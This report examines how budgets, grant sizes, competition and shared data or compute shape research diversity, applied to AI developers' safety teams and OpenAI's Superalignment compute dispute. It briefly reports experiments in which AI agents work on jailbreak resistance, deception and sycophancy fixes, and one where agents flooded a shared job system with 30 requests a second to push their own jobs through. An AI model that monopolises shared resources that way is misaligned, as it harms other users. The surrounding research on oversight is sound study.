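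*Firm Boundaries Matter* also reports that conglomerates with more novel research tend to have decentralised research budgets. This seems to conflict with Argyres and Silverman's finding that centralised companies' inventions were more influential. Part of the explanation may be that headquarters can fund research without making divisions compete for money every year. A team guaranteed several years of money by headquarters has no business unit to please and less reason to exaggerate its prospects. Neither study tested that arrangement directly.

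### Many small grants or a few large ones

Public funders more often argue about whether to give a few researchers a lot of money or many researchers a little. *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?* (Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen, 2019) reviews 92 papers on the subject, found through searches in March 2018. Nineteen studies compared grant size with scientific performance, usually by counting papers or citations. In 17 of them, larger grants were associated with worse performance, made no visible difference, or brought gains that levelled off or shrank above some size. In the other two, larger grants were associated with better performance, but the researchers didn't check whether the gains tailed off.

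The point at which extra money stops helping varies widely. At the US National Institute of General Medical Sciences, laboratories gained little from funding above about $250,000 to $300,000, and their output fell above about $750,000. At the National Institute of Mental Health, returns began to diminish only when a grant exceeded about $4.5 million. A developer can't use these figures to set a team's budget, because a team that trains large models has very different costs from a biology laboratory.

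In 2009 the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute funded 458 projects that met its usual cut-off and another 165 with government stimulus money. The median grant was $1.87 million in the first group and $1.03 million in the second. After adjusting for other differences, researchers found that the two groups had similar citation impact per million dollars.

Shrinking gains favour smaller grants only until the fixed costs of starting a project become too important. Suppose every team must spend 1 unit of money on equipment before it can produce anything, and its output is then the square root of what it has left. If n teams divide 20 units equally, their total output is

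√(n(20 − n))

Two teams produce 6, ten produce 10, and eighteen produce 6 again. This fits Aagaard and colleagues' conclusion that grants can be too small or too large. Several studies they cite suggest research groups of about five to eight people are most productive.

The formula leaves out what the teams work on, as do most of the studies. Aagaard and colleagues use "dispersal" to mean giving smaller shares to more people or groups, so ten small grants for the same approach would count as dispersed. Duplication also looks like extra output, because two teams that publish the same finding produce two papers. Ten teams that always succeed or fail together provide only one chance of a breakthrough. This weakens the argument, made by some supporters of small grants, that each grant is an experiment and so more grants mean more chances.

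### New topics in Japanese life science

Counting new topics is one possible way around this problem. Ohniwa, Takeyasu and Hibino (2023), in *The effectiveness of Japanese public funding to generate emerging topics*, studied 182,810 grants to Japanese life scientists that began between 1991 and 2013. They identified keywords whose use in medical papers was rising unusually fast, then counted how often those keywords appeared in papers by each project's lead researcher during the six years after the grant began.

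Researchers with larger grants used more of these keywords, but doubling the money didn't double the number. Projects that received less than 5 million yen in total gave the best return per yen. At 110 yen to the dollar, that is about $45,000, or three months of compute for one of Anthropic's fellows. Ohniwa and colleagues also counted "highly successful" keywords, which became at least ten times as common within a decade. One was "apoptosis", a form of programmed cell death, from the 1991 list. The average researcher used more of the highly successful keywords as grants grew to 50 million yen, but fewer above that.

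The return per yen is probably biased toward small grants, because it counts everything the lead researcher published in those six years as a result of the grant. Suppose a researcher would have used 10 new keywords without a grant, 11 with a grant of 2 million yen, and 30 with a grant of 20 million yen. Dividing the totals by the cost gives 5.5 keywords per million yen for the small grant and 1.5 for the large one. But the small grant added only 0.5 keywords per million yen, while the large one added 1.

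Two other features of the data could also make small grants look better than large ones. The grants don't cover the lead researcher's salary, so a small grant can look productive because a university is paying for most of the work. The count also leaves out papers by other project members unless the lead researcher is an author, which may hide part of what a large grant produces. Ohniwa and colleagues excluded those papers because they thought counting them could bias the results, particularly for large grants, which tend to involve more people.

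Researchers who work on new topics may also all be working on the same ones. A keyword counts as emerging when many papers are about to use it, and the totals appear to include the same keyword each time it occurs. A hundred researchers who take up one fashionable subject could therefore score as well as a hundred who each start a new one. The small grants did go to a wider range of people, including many without outstanding records, and that may have produced a wider range of ideas, but the keyword count doesn't establish this.

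Madsen and Aagaard (2020), in *Concentration of Danish research funding on individual researchers and research topics*, found that Danish funding went disproportionately to a small elite of researchers and a small group of research areas. They suggest this is partly because public and private funders have overlapping priorities and don't coordinate. Each funder has its own budget, so dividing control of the money didn't prevent this concentration. Madsen and Aagaard didn't compare this with what a single national funder would have done, and one with the same priorities might have concentrated the money just as much.

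### Racing to publish first

Splitting a budget can also affect how carefully teams work. Hill and Stein studied this in *Race to the Bottom* (2025) using the Protein Data Bank, a public archive where biologists deposit three-dimensional protein structures. The archive records when teams were working on the same structure and scores how well each structure fits the experimental data.

Hill and Stein estimated how promising each protein would have looked to someone deciding whether to study it. They used information available beforehand, such as the number of earlier papers about the protein, to predict how many citations its structure would receive. Proteins at the 90th percentile of this scale were 4 percentage points (60%) more likely to be the subject of a race than those at the 10th. Teams also finished the structures of the more promising proteins more than two months sooner, but the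 quality of those structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

Judging by the figures, teams visibly raced over even promising proteins only about a tenth of the time. Scientists crowded towards important work, but most had no recorded rival on the same structure. Some rivals may be missing from the records because they lost the race and gave up. A team may hurry even without a rival, because it usually can't tell whether anyone else is close to finishing.

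Difficulty alone does not seem to explain why more promising proteins had poorer structures. Hill and Stein adjusted for protein complexity, which made little difference. They also looked at structural genomics groups, which have government funding and a mission to cover a wide variety of proteins. These groups care less about being first, and only about 20% of their structures ever appear in a journal, compared with more than 80% of other structures. The link between a protein's promise and poorer structures was weaker in these groups, whereas it should have been equally strong in both settings if difficulty were the whole explanation.

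In an experiment that supports the same conclusion, Hill and Stein gave scientists from several fields descriptions of projects and randomly varied how much competition they should expect. Those who expected more competition said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks.

Later teams made up most of the lost quality by solving the same proteins again, but that usually required a new experiment. Assuming a typical structure costs about $120,000, Hill and Stein estimate that these repairs have cost $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion since the archive began in 1971. Other estimates of the cost per structure widen the range to $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion. More careful first attempts could have avoided this duplication. A safety team can't always rely on a later repair, because the developer may already have released the model by the time anyone repeats a rushed test.

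The structural genomics groups provide the closest evidence here of what happens when researchers are rewarded differently. Their mission is to cover many proteins, and they have less to gain from beating a rival to a famous one. People who care less about recognition may be more likely to join such a group, which weakens the comparison. Still, it suggests that a developer could reduce rushed work by changing what earns credit, whether or not it also changes who controls the money.

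### The time it takes to ask for money

Competing for funding takes up researchers' time before any research begins. *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (Schweiger, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports that a grant proposal takes about 25 to 50 days to write and that funders typically accept 10% to 25% of proposals. Applicants therefore spend a combined 100 to 500 days on proposals per funded project. In general, if a proposal costs c to prepare and a fraction s of proposals succeed, applicants spend c/s per grant awarded. When c/s equals the size of the grant, applicants together spend as much on proposals as the funder gives out.

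When success rates are low, applicants as a group can easily lose money. One private computer science competition funded 2 of 1,090 applications and awarded $120,000 in total, so applicants lost money overall if the average application took more than about $110 worth of work.

The expense may not help funders find the best projects. Schweiger and colleagues report that reviewers of the same proposal often disagree, and that their scores predict later citations weakly or not at all. Reviewers may be able to tell sound proposals from flawed ones but have trouble ranking the best. The process can also discourage unusual work. At the European Research Council, applicants with a history of high-risk research were at a disadvantage, mainly in the first round, when panels saw only a short description and a CV.

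Guaranteed funding doesn't always produce more original research, though. In a Japanese comparison that Schweiger and colleagues cite, papers with competitive funding were more novel overall than papers funded through universities' regular budgets. The advantage came from senior, high-status and male researchers. Among junior, lower-status and female researchers, competitive funding was associated with less novel papers. This suggests that internal competition could suit a developer's established teams better than its new ones, although the comparison doesn't establish cause.

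*Some Tradeoffs of Competition in Grant Contests* (Myers, 2024) argues that time spent writing proposals is often useful, because scientists develop their ideas as they write. This challenges another assumption in the case against competition, that the time is wasted. In an earlier survey, scientists who had competed for US federal grants said that about 38% of the time they spent preparing proposals contributed directly to their scholarship. If that proportion is right, the time lost per funded project falls from 100–500 days to 62–310 days. Myers suspects that the true proportion is higher, since scientists who dislike paperwork have an incentive to understate its value.

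Myers analysed a survey of 2,640 professors at major American universities, who expected to spend about seven hours a week seeking funding over the next five years. Among professors who expected similar amounts of funding, those who planned to spend more time seeking it did not expect to do significantly less research. Teaching and administration cut into expected research time much more. This suggests that not every hour spent on a proposal is lost to research, but the evidence is weak because these are forecasts and only about 3% of invited professors completed the survey.

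### From thousands of grants to twenty teams

A developer with five to twenty safety teams needs to know whether separate budgets would lead the teams to duplicate each other's work, but most of these studies did not measure that.

| Source | What varied | What the researchers measured | Could it reveal duplication? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argyres and colleagues | Whether headquarters or business units paid | Range of fields citing a patent | No |
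| Seru | Whether a conglomerate bought the company | Citations per patent | No |
| Aagaard and colleagues | Size of grants | Mostly papers and citations | No |
| Ohniwa and colleagues | Size and type of grants | Use of fast-rising keywords | No |
| Madsen and Aagaard | Researchers and topics within Denmark | Where the money went | Partly |
| Hill and Stein | How promising a protein looked | Races, speed and quality | Yes |

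The corporate studies are the most relevant to who should control the budget, because they concern headquarters and the units beneath it. They suggest that researchers respond to whoever pays them, and that the threat of losing funding can discourage novel work. But they don't show whether separate budgets make teams choose different approaches.

The evidence on grant size is harder to apply to a developer. Public grants often add to salaries, buildings and equipment that a university already provides, whereas a developer pays for nearly everything its teams use. Public funders can also rely on averages. If each project has an independent 5% chance of a breakthrough, a funder with 2,000 projects can expect about 100 breakthroughs. A developer has a 60% chance of getting none from ten such projects, and a 36% chance from twenty. The developer therefore has more reason to care which projects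 it chooses and whether they would all fail from the same cause.

Bidding for money should be much less of a burden for a developer than for universities. Suppose each five-person team spends 25 to 50 days a year on proposals, as academics do for a single application. At 220 working days per person, that is between 2% and 5% of the team's time, and a developer is unlikely to reject most of what its own teams propose. A manager can also read the proposals together and notice overlaps. Aagaard and colleagues cite a complaint that reviewers for public funders often can't do this because they don't see which projects already have funding.

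Hill and Stein's findings probably carry over most easily, since a race needs only two teams. The rival team may also work elsewhere. If a developer merges two interpretability teams that are racing to publish the same result, a university or another AI company could still publish it first.

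## How sharing data, results and compute changes the choice

Two safety teams inside one AI company study the same models, run experiments on the same machines and can read each other's results as soon as someone writes them down. This sharing affects how much a second team adds to an approach, and therefore how much it matters if both teams choose the same one.

### From patients to findings

In Mosca's model, a patient who goes to one hospital brings nothing to the others, whereas a research finding can be shared with every team. Suppose a team builds a tool that saves each of five teams two weeks of work. The developer gains ten weeks in total, and would gain nothing more if another team built the same tool. But two teams that build the same tool have to share the credit, as hospitals share patients, so they may compete to build a tool that the developer needs only once.

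Sharing results is also easier than moving patients, so a developer rarely needs to duplicate work just to make it accessible. But results don't always reach other teams in a useful form. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried several ways for AI agents to share findings while working on an alignment problem. In early runs, the agents did best when each had its own copy of all the findings to browse. Keyword search worked less well because an agent had to know what to look for.

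A result from one model may also fail to apply to another. The agents in that project developed their methods on small models. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the project, reports that one of the best methods produced no statistically significant improvement when the company tried it on Claude Sonnet 4. A second team that repeats an approach on a different model may therefore duplicate less work than it seems to.

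Research teams with separate salary budgets may still share one pool of compute, so one team's experiments can delay another's. Hospitals also have separate budgets, but when one buys a scanner, its neighbour's budget stays the same.

### Shared data and shared failures

Teams that study the same models with the same data, tools and assumptions are more likely to succeed or fail together. This higher correlation ρ lowers the second-attempt value, k = (1 − p)(1 − ρ).

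A fall in k affects a planner more than it affects rivals. A planner puts both teams on the better approach when the other approach is worth at most k times as much, while rivals choose the same approach up to (1 + k)/2. If k falls by 0.1, the planner's threshold falls by 0.1 but the rivals' falls by only 0.05. The gap between them, (1 − k)/2, therefore widens. With a 50% chance of success for each team, the figures are:

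| | Independent attempts (ρ = 0) | Mostly shared failures (ρ = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Second-attempt value, k | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Rivals crowd if the other approach is worth at most | 0.75 as much | 0.55 as much |
| A planner would if it is worth at most | 0.50 as much | 0.10 as much |
| Gap between the thresholds | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Most a planner could gain by separating rivals who crowd | 17% | 41% |

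Sharing data can lead competing teams to choose different approaches. Teams that try the same approach with the same data will probably succeed or fail together, so a team gains less extra credit by choosing the approach its rival is already trying. In the earlier example, where approach A was worth 10 points and B was worth 6, both teams chose A when their attempts were independent. If their results on the same approach had a correlation of 0.8, one team would choose A and the other B.

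If B is worth only 5 points, both teams choose A in either case. When their attempts are independent, the developer loses nothing, because it can expect 7.5 points whether the teams separate or not. When the attempts have a correlation of 0.8, it can expect 5.5 points if both teams choose A and 7.5 if they separate.

Sharing usually has benefits that offset some of this. Suppose a shared toolkit raises each team's chance of success on either approach from 50% to 70%, but also raises the correlation from 0 to 0.8. Two teams on A now have a 74% chance of at least one success, slightly less than the 75% they had without the toolkit. If one team moves to B, the developer can expect 10.5 points, up from 7.5. But neither team has a reason to move, because each expects 3.7 points of credit if it stays on A and 3.5 if it switches to B. The developer therefore benefits from the toolkit only if it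 also gets the teams to work on different approaches.

A flaw in a shared toolkit could make two approaches fail together. If either approach would be enough to prevent some harm, and each has a 70% chance of working, the chance of preventing the harm is 91% when the two outcomes are independent. It falls to 74% when their correlation is 0.8.

Sharing a measure of success can be as risky as sharing a tool. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had three teams of eight AI agents train a small model to resist jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Each team had one benchmark to improve on. All three teams improved on their own benchmark, but when the researchers ran each team's best method on three benchmarks the team had never seen, the average result barely changed. The other seven agents on each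 team had aimed at the same benchmark, so their methods probably had the same weakness.

### Sharing progress along the way

The formula for k assumes that neither team helps the other. Teams that share partial results can do better than it predicts.

*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) compared AI agents that worked alone with identical agents that could read each other's notes and results. One test used 25 unfamiliar games whose rules the agents had to work out by playing. On one game, a single agent succeeded 9% of the time, and at least one of three independent agents succeeded 26% of the time. Three agents that communicated succeeded 90% of the time. Adding two communicating agents therefore raised the success rate by 81 percentage points, which is impossible under the formula unless the agents' attempts are negatively correlated.

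When a second team adds more than the first, so that k is above 1, both thresholds are also above 1. Both teams would then work on the more valuable approach whether they chose as rivals or a planner assigned them, so there would be no harmful crowding to correct.

Across all 25 games, teams of five communicating agents won 8.0% of the time, compared with 2.2% for the best of five independent agents. Most of the improvement came from a few games. The agents also had instructions to start with different approaches, to adopt a colleague's approach only after it produced a clearly better result, and to keep at least one variation of their own. The experiment therefore supports combining sharing with deliberate variety, but doesn't show what sharing alone would have achieved.

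Communication didn't always help. Independent agents did better when each had little computing time, because communicating agents used some of theirs to coordinate. Two communicating agents also did no better than two independent ones on a set of tasks where they couldn't reliably tell which unfinished solution was best. Partial progress may be similarly hard to judge in much safety research. It may take years to find out whether a theory of how models deceive people is right, although a team can quickly check whether a change makes a model refuse more jailbreaks.

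### Hiding dead ends

Teams also have to be willing to share their progress. Akcigit and Liu (2013), in *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition*, explain why competitors often hide their failures. In their model, two firms start on a risky line of research that could bring a large reward or turn out to be a dead end. They can switch to a safe line with a smaller reward. The first firm to finish a line takes its whole reward. Everyone can see a success, but only the firm that discovers a dead end knows about it.

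A firm that finds the risky line is a dead end quietly switches to the safe one, while its rival keeps wasting time on the risky line. The firm has a reason to keep its finding secret only if the safe line is worth something, but any positive reward is enough. Research teams nearly always have something else worth working on, so teams that compete for credit would usually have a similar reason to stay quiet.

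Secrecy can also make a team abandon a good approach. Suppose a risky approach is equally likely to be good or a dead end, and is worth 10 points if it is good. A safe approach is worth 4 points. Each of two teams has a 60% chance of finding out within a year whether the risky approach works. At the end of the year, one team has learned nothing and heard nothing from the other.

If teams always report dead ends, the silence means only that the other team hasn't finished. The risky approach still has an even chance of being good, so its expected value is 5 points. If teams hide dead ends, the other team may be silent because it found one, so the chance that the approach is good falls to 29% and its expected value to 2.9 points. The team then switches to the safe approach. Akcigit and Liu find that when this happens, the less productive firm always gives up first. These expected values leave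 out how long each approach would take and who would finish first.

They propose that a third party collect regular payments from both firms and reward whichever one reports a dead end. A developer could simply give credit for a well-documented failure. AI agents make the documentation easier. Wen and colleagues point out that the agents' logs record every failed experiment by default, while human researchers usually publish only what worked.

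A list of failures is more useful if it explains why each approach failed. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) includes instructions for research agents to keep a shared register that separates disproved approaches from stuck ones. The agents should reopen a stuck approach when someone thinks of a new way to test it.

### When everyone follows the same result

Sharing a failed result can do harm if the failure was bad luck. Suppose a good approach has a 40% chance of failing its first small trial. If one team runs the trial and everyone believes the result, there is a 40% chance that all the teams will abandon the approach. If three teams run independent trials without sharing the results, the chance that all three abandon it is only 6.4%. But if the approach doesn't work, they have paid for three trials instead of one. Secrecy is therefore more useful when trials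 are cheap and unreliable.

*The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) calls this danger premature convergence and argues that researchers with different assumptions and methods keep more hypotheses alive. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) cites earlier research finding that dense communication spreads good solutions quickly but ends exploration early, while dividing an organisation into separate groups preserves its diversity. The instructions in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* combine the two approaches by having agents work independently and record their own findings before they share anything.

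Even accurate information can reduce the variety of projects. *Maximizing the value of science* (Mandler, 2011) models scientists who choose projects one after another, each knowing how valuable all the earlier projects turned out to be. A project in a successful field is the best choice for the next scientist, but a project in a new field could lead to many more projects.

For example, suppose ten scientists each choose one project. Projects in the established field are worth 1 point each. The first project in a new field has a 25% chance of being worth 3 points and is otherwise worth nothing. If it succeeds, every later scientist can also do a 3-point project there. The first scientist prefers the established field, because 1 point is better than an expected 0.75. The next nine make the same choice, for a total of 10 points. If the first scientist had tried the new field, the expected total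 would have been 14.25.

In Mandler's model, a scientist who knows less about the established field is more likely to start a new one. Mandler's example is particle physics in the late 1960s, when much of the field had adopted a theory called the bootstrap model. A Soviet group far from the centre of that work kept studying gauge fields, which later became the basis of the standard model of particle physics. But isolated groups can also spend years on bad ideas, and historians have less reason to remember those groups. A developer can encourage new lines of research without keeping a team ignorant, by asking it to start something new and rewarding it for what others later build on its work.

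That reward may be hard to arrange, because researchers often gain little from results that others improve. *Diversity and Technological Progress* (Acemoglu, 2011) models a scientist who divides time between a technology that people use now and one that may replace it. Improving the current technology brings an immediate reward, but by the time the future technology comes into use, someone else may have produced a better version, in which case the scientist gets nothing for working on it.

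Suppose the future technology has a 90% chance of replacing the current one, and the scientist's chance of improving either technology is the square root of the share of time spent on it. If nobody else can build on the results, the scientist and society would both want 40% of the time spent on the future technology. Now suppose others have an even chance of making each result 50% better. The scientist would then spend only about 16% of the time on the future technology, while society would want 50%. In this example, making results easier to build on makes work on the future technology more valuable to society but less rewarding for the scientist. A safety team choosing between safeguards for today's models and safeguards for much more capable ones could face the same conflict.

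Acemoglu notes that researchers with unusual interests or beliefs partly correct the problem, since some will work on the future technology anyway. But they help a group only if the others learn what they know. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which groups of four AI agents chose between two options. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, while the facts that favoured the right one were known only to individual agents. A single agent with all the facts almost always chose correctly, but groups did so only 17% to 36% of the time with most of the models tested, and about 85% of the time with Mythos 5. A shared forum is little help if members don't mention what only they know, or if the group ignores them when they do.

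### Compute as a queue

Sharing compute creates a different problem, because two teams can't use the same processor at the same time. Suppose a developer divides 100 processors in proportion to what teams request, as Taiwan's hospital insurer divides its capped budget in proportion to what hospitals claim. If five teams ask for 20 each, they each get 20. If one of them asks for 40 instead, it gets 33 and the others get fewer than 17. If they all ask for 40, each gets 20 again, and the manager can no longer tell who needs more.

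A first-come, first-served queue doesn't remove the temptation. In the simplest standard model of a queue, jobs arrive at random and vary in length. If a cluster can complete m jobs a day and receives an average of a, the average time from submitting a job to getting the result, in days, is

1/(m − a)

Suppose the cluster can complete 10 jobs a day, and five teams submit a total of 8 in equal shares. Results take half a day on average. If one team submits an extra job each day, the average rises to a full day. Each day's jobs then spend a combined 9 days waiting or running, up from 4. That team bears only 1.8 of the 5 extra days, including the time for its new job. The other teams bear the remaining 3.2, so the team may submit a job that isn't worth the total delay.

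The developer could prevent this by giving each team its own fifth of the cluster. A team that submitted too many jobs would then delay only itself. But each small cluster could complete only 2 jobs a day, and with 1.6 arriving each day, results would take an average of 2.5 days. The shared cluster would not become that slow until it received 9.6 jobs a day. So the developer might do better to keep the cluster shared and charge teams for the delay they cause, much as Sonin and colleagues propose charging players for what their spending takes from others.

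Pooling compute helps less when teams can plan their experiments to keep their own machines busy. In *Athanor*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave each of four AI agents a machine with eight graphics processors. The agents' jobs occupied the processors for 93% of the available time.

Queues can also break down. In one of Anthropic's experiments, AI agents managed jobs for a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They set up programs that contacted the system 30 times a second to get their own jobs through. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

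### AI agents that do alignment research in parallel

Researchers can use AI agents to separate the effects of sharing from those of competing for credit, since several agents can work towards one goal with no careers or budgets at stake. If the agents still choose the same work, competition for credit can't be the reason.

Wen and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 work on weak-to-strong supervision, a test case for scalable oversight in which a weaker model teaches a stronger one. The agents designed and ran their own experiments and shared their findings and code. A score of 0 means the stronger model ended up no better than its teacher, and a score of 1 means it did as well as it would have with the correct answers.

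Without assigned directions, the agents soon settled on a few methods, such as self-training. The researchers also ran a team in which each agent had a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or giving some of the training data more weight. This team's ideas stayed more varied, and it progressed faster, reaching a score of 0.97 after five days. Anthropic reports that the team without starting points made much less progress, though it still reached almost three times the 0.23 that two researchers had achieved in a week of tuning existing methods. There was only one team of each kind, so some of the difference could be luck.

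More detailed assignments worked badly. In earlier runs, Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large set of specific research ideas for the agents to follow. Many were again about self-training, and others sounded good but failed in practice. A vague direction let the agents change their plans when early results were poor.

The follow-up by Chen and colleagues gives more reason for caution about assigned starting points. Teams of five agents, running on the newer Claude Opus 4.8, tried to fix ten known failures in small models, including deception and jailbreaks. The agents converged strongly. For sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, 98% of the proposed methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers.

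To see whether different starting points would help, the researchers ran three kinds of team on jailbreaks, seven times each. One kind received no human ideas, one received a single idea for all five agents, and one received a different idea for each agent. The researchers sorted the agents' proposals into eight families of methods and measured their variety with Shannon entropy, which is 0 bits if every proposal belongs to the same family and 3 bits if the proposals are spread equally over all eight.

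Teams with five human ideas started with more variety than teams with one (1.9 bits versus 1.5), but the difference disappeared within about 20 proposals. In the second half of the search, all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits, which is equivalent to 92% of proposals belonging to one family and the rest to another. The teams with no human ideas finished slightly ahead, though the differences were within the margin of error.

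The two projects differ in ways that could explain the conflicting results. Chen and colleagues studied failures that already had well-known remedies, and all their agents read the same review of earlier research. Converging on a good remedy may do little harm. Weak-to-strong supervision was a more open problem, where the first method agents thought of was less likely to be the best. Starting points may therefore matter most when nobody knows which approach will work. However, Chen and colleagues' seven runs of each kind are stronger evidence than a single comparison.

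Sharing itself may have helped the agents. When Chen and colleagues removed the shared forum from a project on sycophancy, the best method closed 17.1% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, down from 23.3%. But they ran each version only once for this comparison, and repeated runs of the same version had differed by more than these 6.2 percentage points.

Zhou and colleagues observed both convergence and useful sharing in one project. Their four agents, copies of Claude Opus 5.5, were training a small general-purpose model, which is not safety research. Within an hour, all four had chosen the same public dataset as their main source from a pool of 447. They had not yet written each other any notes, so the most likely explanation is that copies of one model had the same idea of what would work.

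When the agents began sharing in earnest about 15 hours later, their results improved. One agent found that its model often got stuck repeating itself, and worked out how to train it not to. The other three adopted the fix within hours. The best model any agent trained alone scored 61.7, and combining the agents' models raised the score to 65.5.

The shared choice of data was hard to undo. On the second day, one agent noticed that the whole team depended on a single dataset and trained a new model on other data. It scored about 55 when the team's best was near 62, so the agent dropped it. But the new model had been refined far less than the team's best, and no agent compared two datasets under equal conditions. A developer could make the same mistake when comparing a new approach with an established one.

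Human teams would probably converge less than these agents, because people differ in training and experience. Anthropic found that copies of one model can make very similar choices. In one experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently gave part of a software project the same name, "mvp-game-loop". If copies also make the same mistakes, adding more of them to an approach raises ρ much more than adding people would. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a team of different models might converge less.

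Anthropic also compared assigned work with free choice in a search for software vulnerabilities. Some agents worked independently on assigned sections of code, while a group of 45 shared a forum and chose where to look. With Claude Mythos Preview, the independent agents found 21 vulnerabilities, and the group found 266 using about four times as much computation. About half of the group's discoveries were outside the code assigned to the independent agents, and within that code the two methods were about equally efficient. Both methods found 12 of the same vulnerabilities, so the group missed nine that the independent agents found.

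## How AI developers divide their safety work

In July 2023, OpenAI promised one safety team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. It disbanded the team ten months later. People who knew the team's work said it had never received anything close to that amount. Developers rarely publish how much each team gets or who decides, so the reporting on this team is an unusual look at how one company divided its computing power.

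### OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its compute

The Superalignment team's job was to find ways to control AI systems smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike. OpenAI planned to provide the promised 20% over four years.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) draws on accounts from half a dozen people familiar with the team. One said nobody ever explained how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each year, or 1% or 2% in the first three years and the rest in the fourth.

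These readings are far apart. The promise also covered only what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the team's share of the total would shrink as the company grew. Suppose OpenAI used exactly that amount of compute in the first year and then doubled its total every year. The team would get these shares of the company's compute:

| Reading of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
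| 20% of the 2023 amount every year | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% |
| 5% of the 2023 amount every year | 5% | 2.5% | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| 1% for three years, then 17% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 2.1% |

In practice, the team's compute came out of OpenAI's ordinary budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. Researchers could also request "flex" compute, extra processors for projects that came up between quarterly meetings. Kahn's sources said senior managers routinely refused the team's flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions.

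According to Tech Brew, an April 2026 *New Yorker* investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz put the team's share of compute at about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware. Even that could have been on schedule if OpenAI had planned to deliver most of the compute in the fourth year, so the promise gave the team very little to plan with.

Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI didn't respond to his questions. But Leike said publicly when he resigned that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Five sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the one person with enough influence to argue for its share. But another source said the team had lacked compute from the start.

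So OpenAI had made a public promise to the team without giving it control of any compute. OpenAI's managers still decided every quarter what the team could use, and their decision depended partly on who spoke for it. This is the lobbying that Scharfstein and Stein describe. In their model, a chief executive gives discontented division heads a larger budget to stop them leaving, but Leike was discontented and did leave. One possible reason for the difference is that the executive in the model is mostly spending investors' money, whereas any processors that went to Superalignment would have come from other research that OpenAI's managers wanted.

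### After the team closed

When Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, about 25 people remained on the team. OpenAI told them it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. Goldman (2024) cites a Bloomberg report that their work would become part of the company's broader research.

Safety researchers who sit with the people training a model may get to study it sooner and have their methods adopted more easily. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, is open to the change but accepts that critics had good reason to doubt whether the new structure would give safety enough priority. But once safety experiments run under the same budget as everyone else's, outsiders can no longer ask what share the safety team received.

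Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also described a change in research priorities when they answered Leike. Their plan put much more weight on testing models under development than on theories about how to make future, more powerful models safe. Altman later told the *New Yorker* that OpenAI would still "run safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". A company can therefore keep the same number of safety researchers but stop pursuing an approach if the people who control its compute no longer believe in it.

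More researchers left, including Collin Burns, who appears on a list of departures that Fortune (2024) published in August. Burns was first author of the Superalignment team's December 2023 paper on weak-to-strong supervision. Work on the approach continued at Anthropic, which Leike joined and which by 2026 was running teams of AI agents on the same problem. The field can stay diversified when one company drops an approach, provided that another company wants to pursue it and can hire people who know how. This does little to help the company that dropped it, which still has to make its own models safe.

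### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's research pages have listed separate teams for alignment, interpretability and societal impacts, along with a Frontier Red Team that tests models for dangerous abilities. The company estimated that safety took 6% of its AI research compute in one week of July 2026. That figure covers all of this kind of work, so it isn't comparable to the 1% to 2% reported for Superalignment, which was one team among several at OpenAI. It also doesn't show how that compute was divided between areas such as interpretability and evaluations.

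Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October to sell shares to the public, describes who controls the company. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, elects a majority of the board. The seven co-founders jointly hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

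None of these bodies is likely to decide which team gets processors next month. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company*, quotes Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, as saying that the trust has no authority over day-to-day decisions. It can, however, delay or stop the release of a model on safety grounds. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that investors should ask whether the authority to pause a release would remain after a missed revenue target.

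The power to stop a release can affect research budgets indirectly. If managers know that someone may block a launch, they have a reason to pay for tests that would satisfy that person, but less reason to pay for interpretability research that might produce results in five years. A strong veto could therefore increase safety spending while narrowing the range of research it funds.

Compute is probably scarcer than cash for Anthropic's safety teams. According to Mowshowitz, the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. It had also committed to spending about $800 billion on compute and would need more. Mowshowitz reads the filing as a plan to have AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors, which Anthropic considers necessary to keep up with its rivals. Safety experiments would then compete with that work for processors.

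Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, reports that experts think Anthropic has wide leeway in measuring whether it is benefiting society. It would have similar leeway in what it counts as safety spending, since a company can reasonably classify the same monitoring system as safety research, product development or security.

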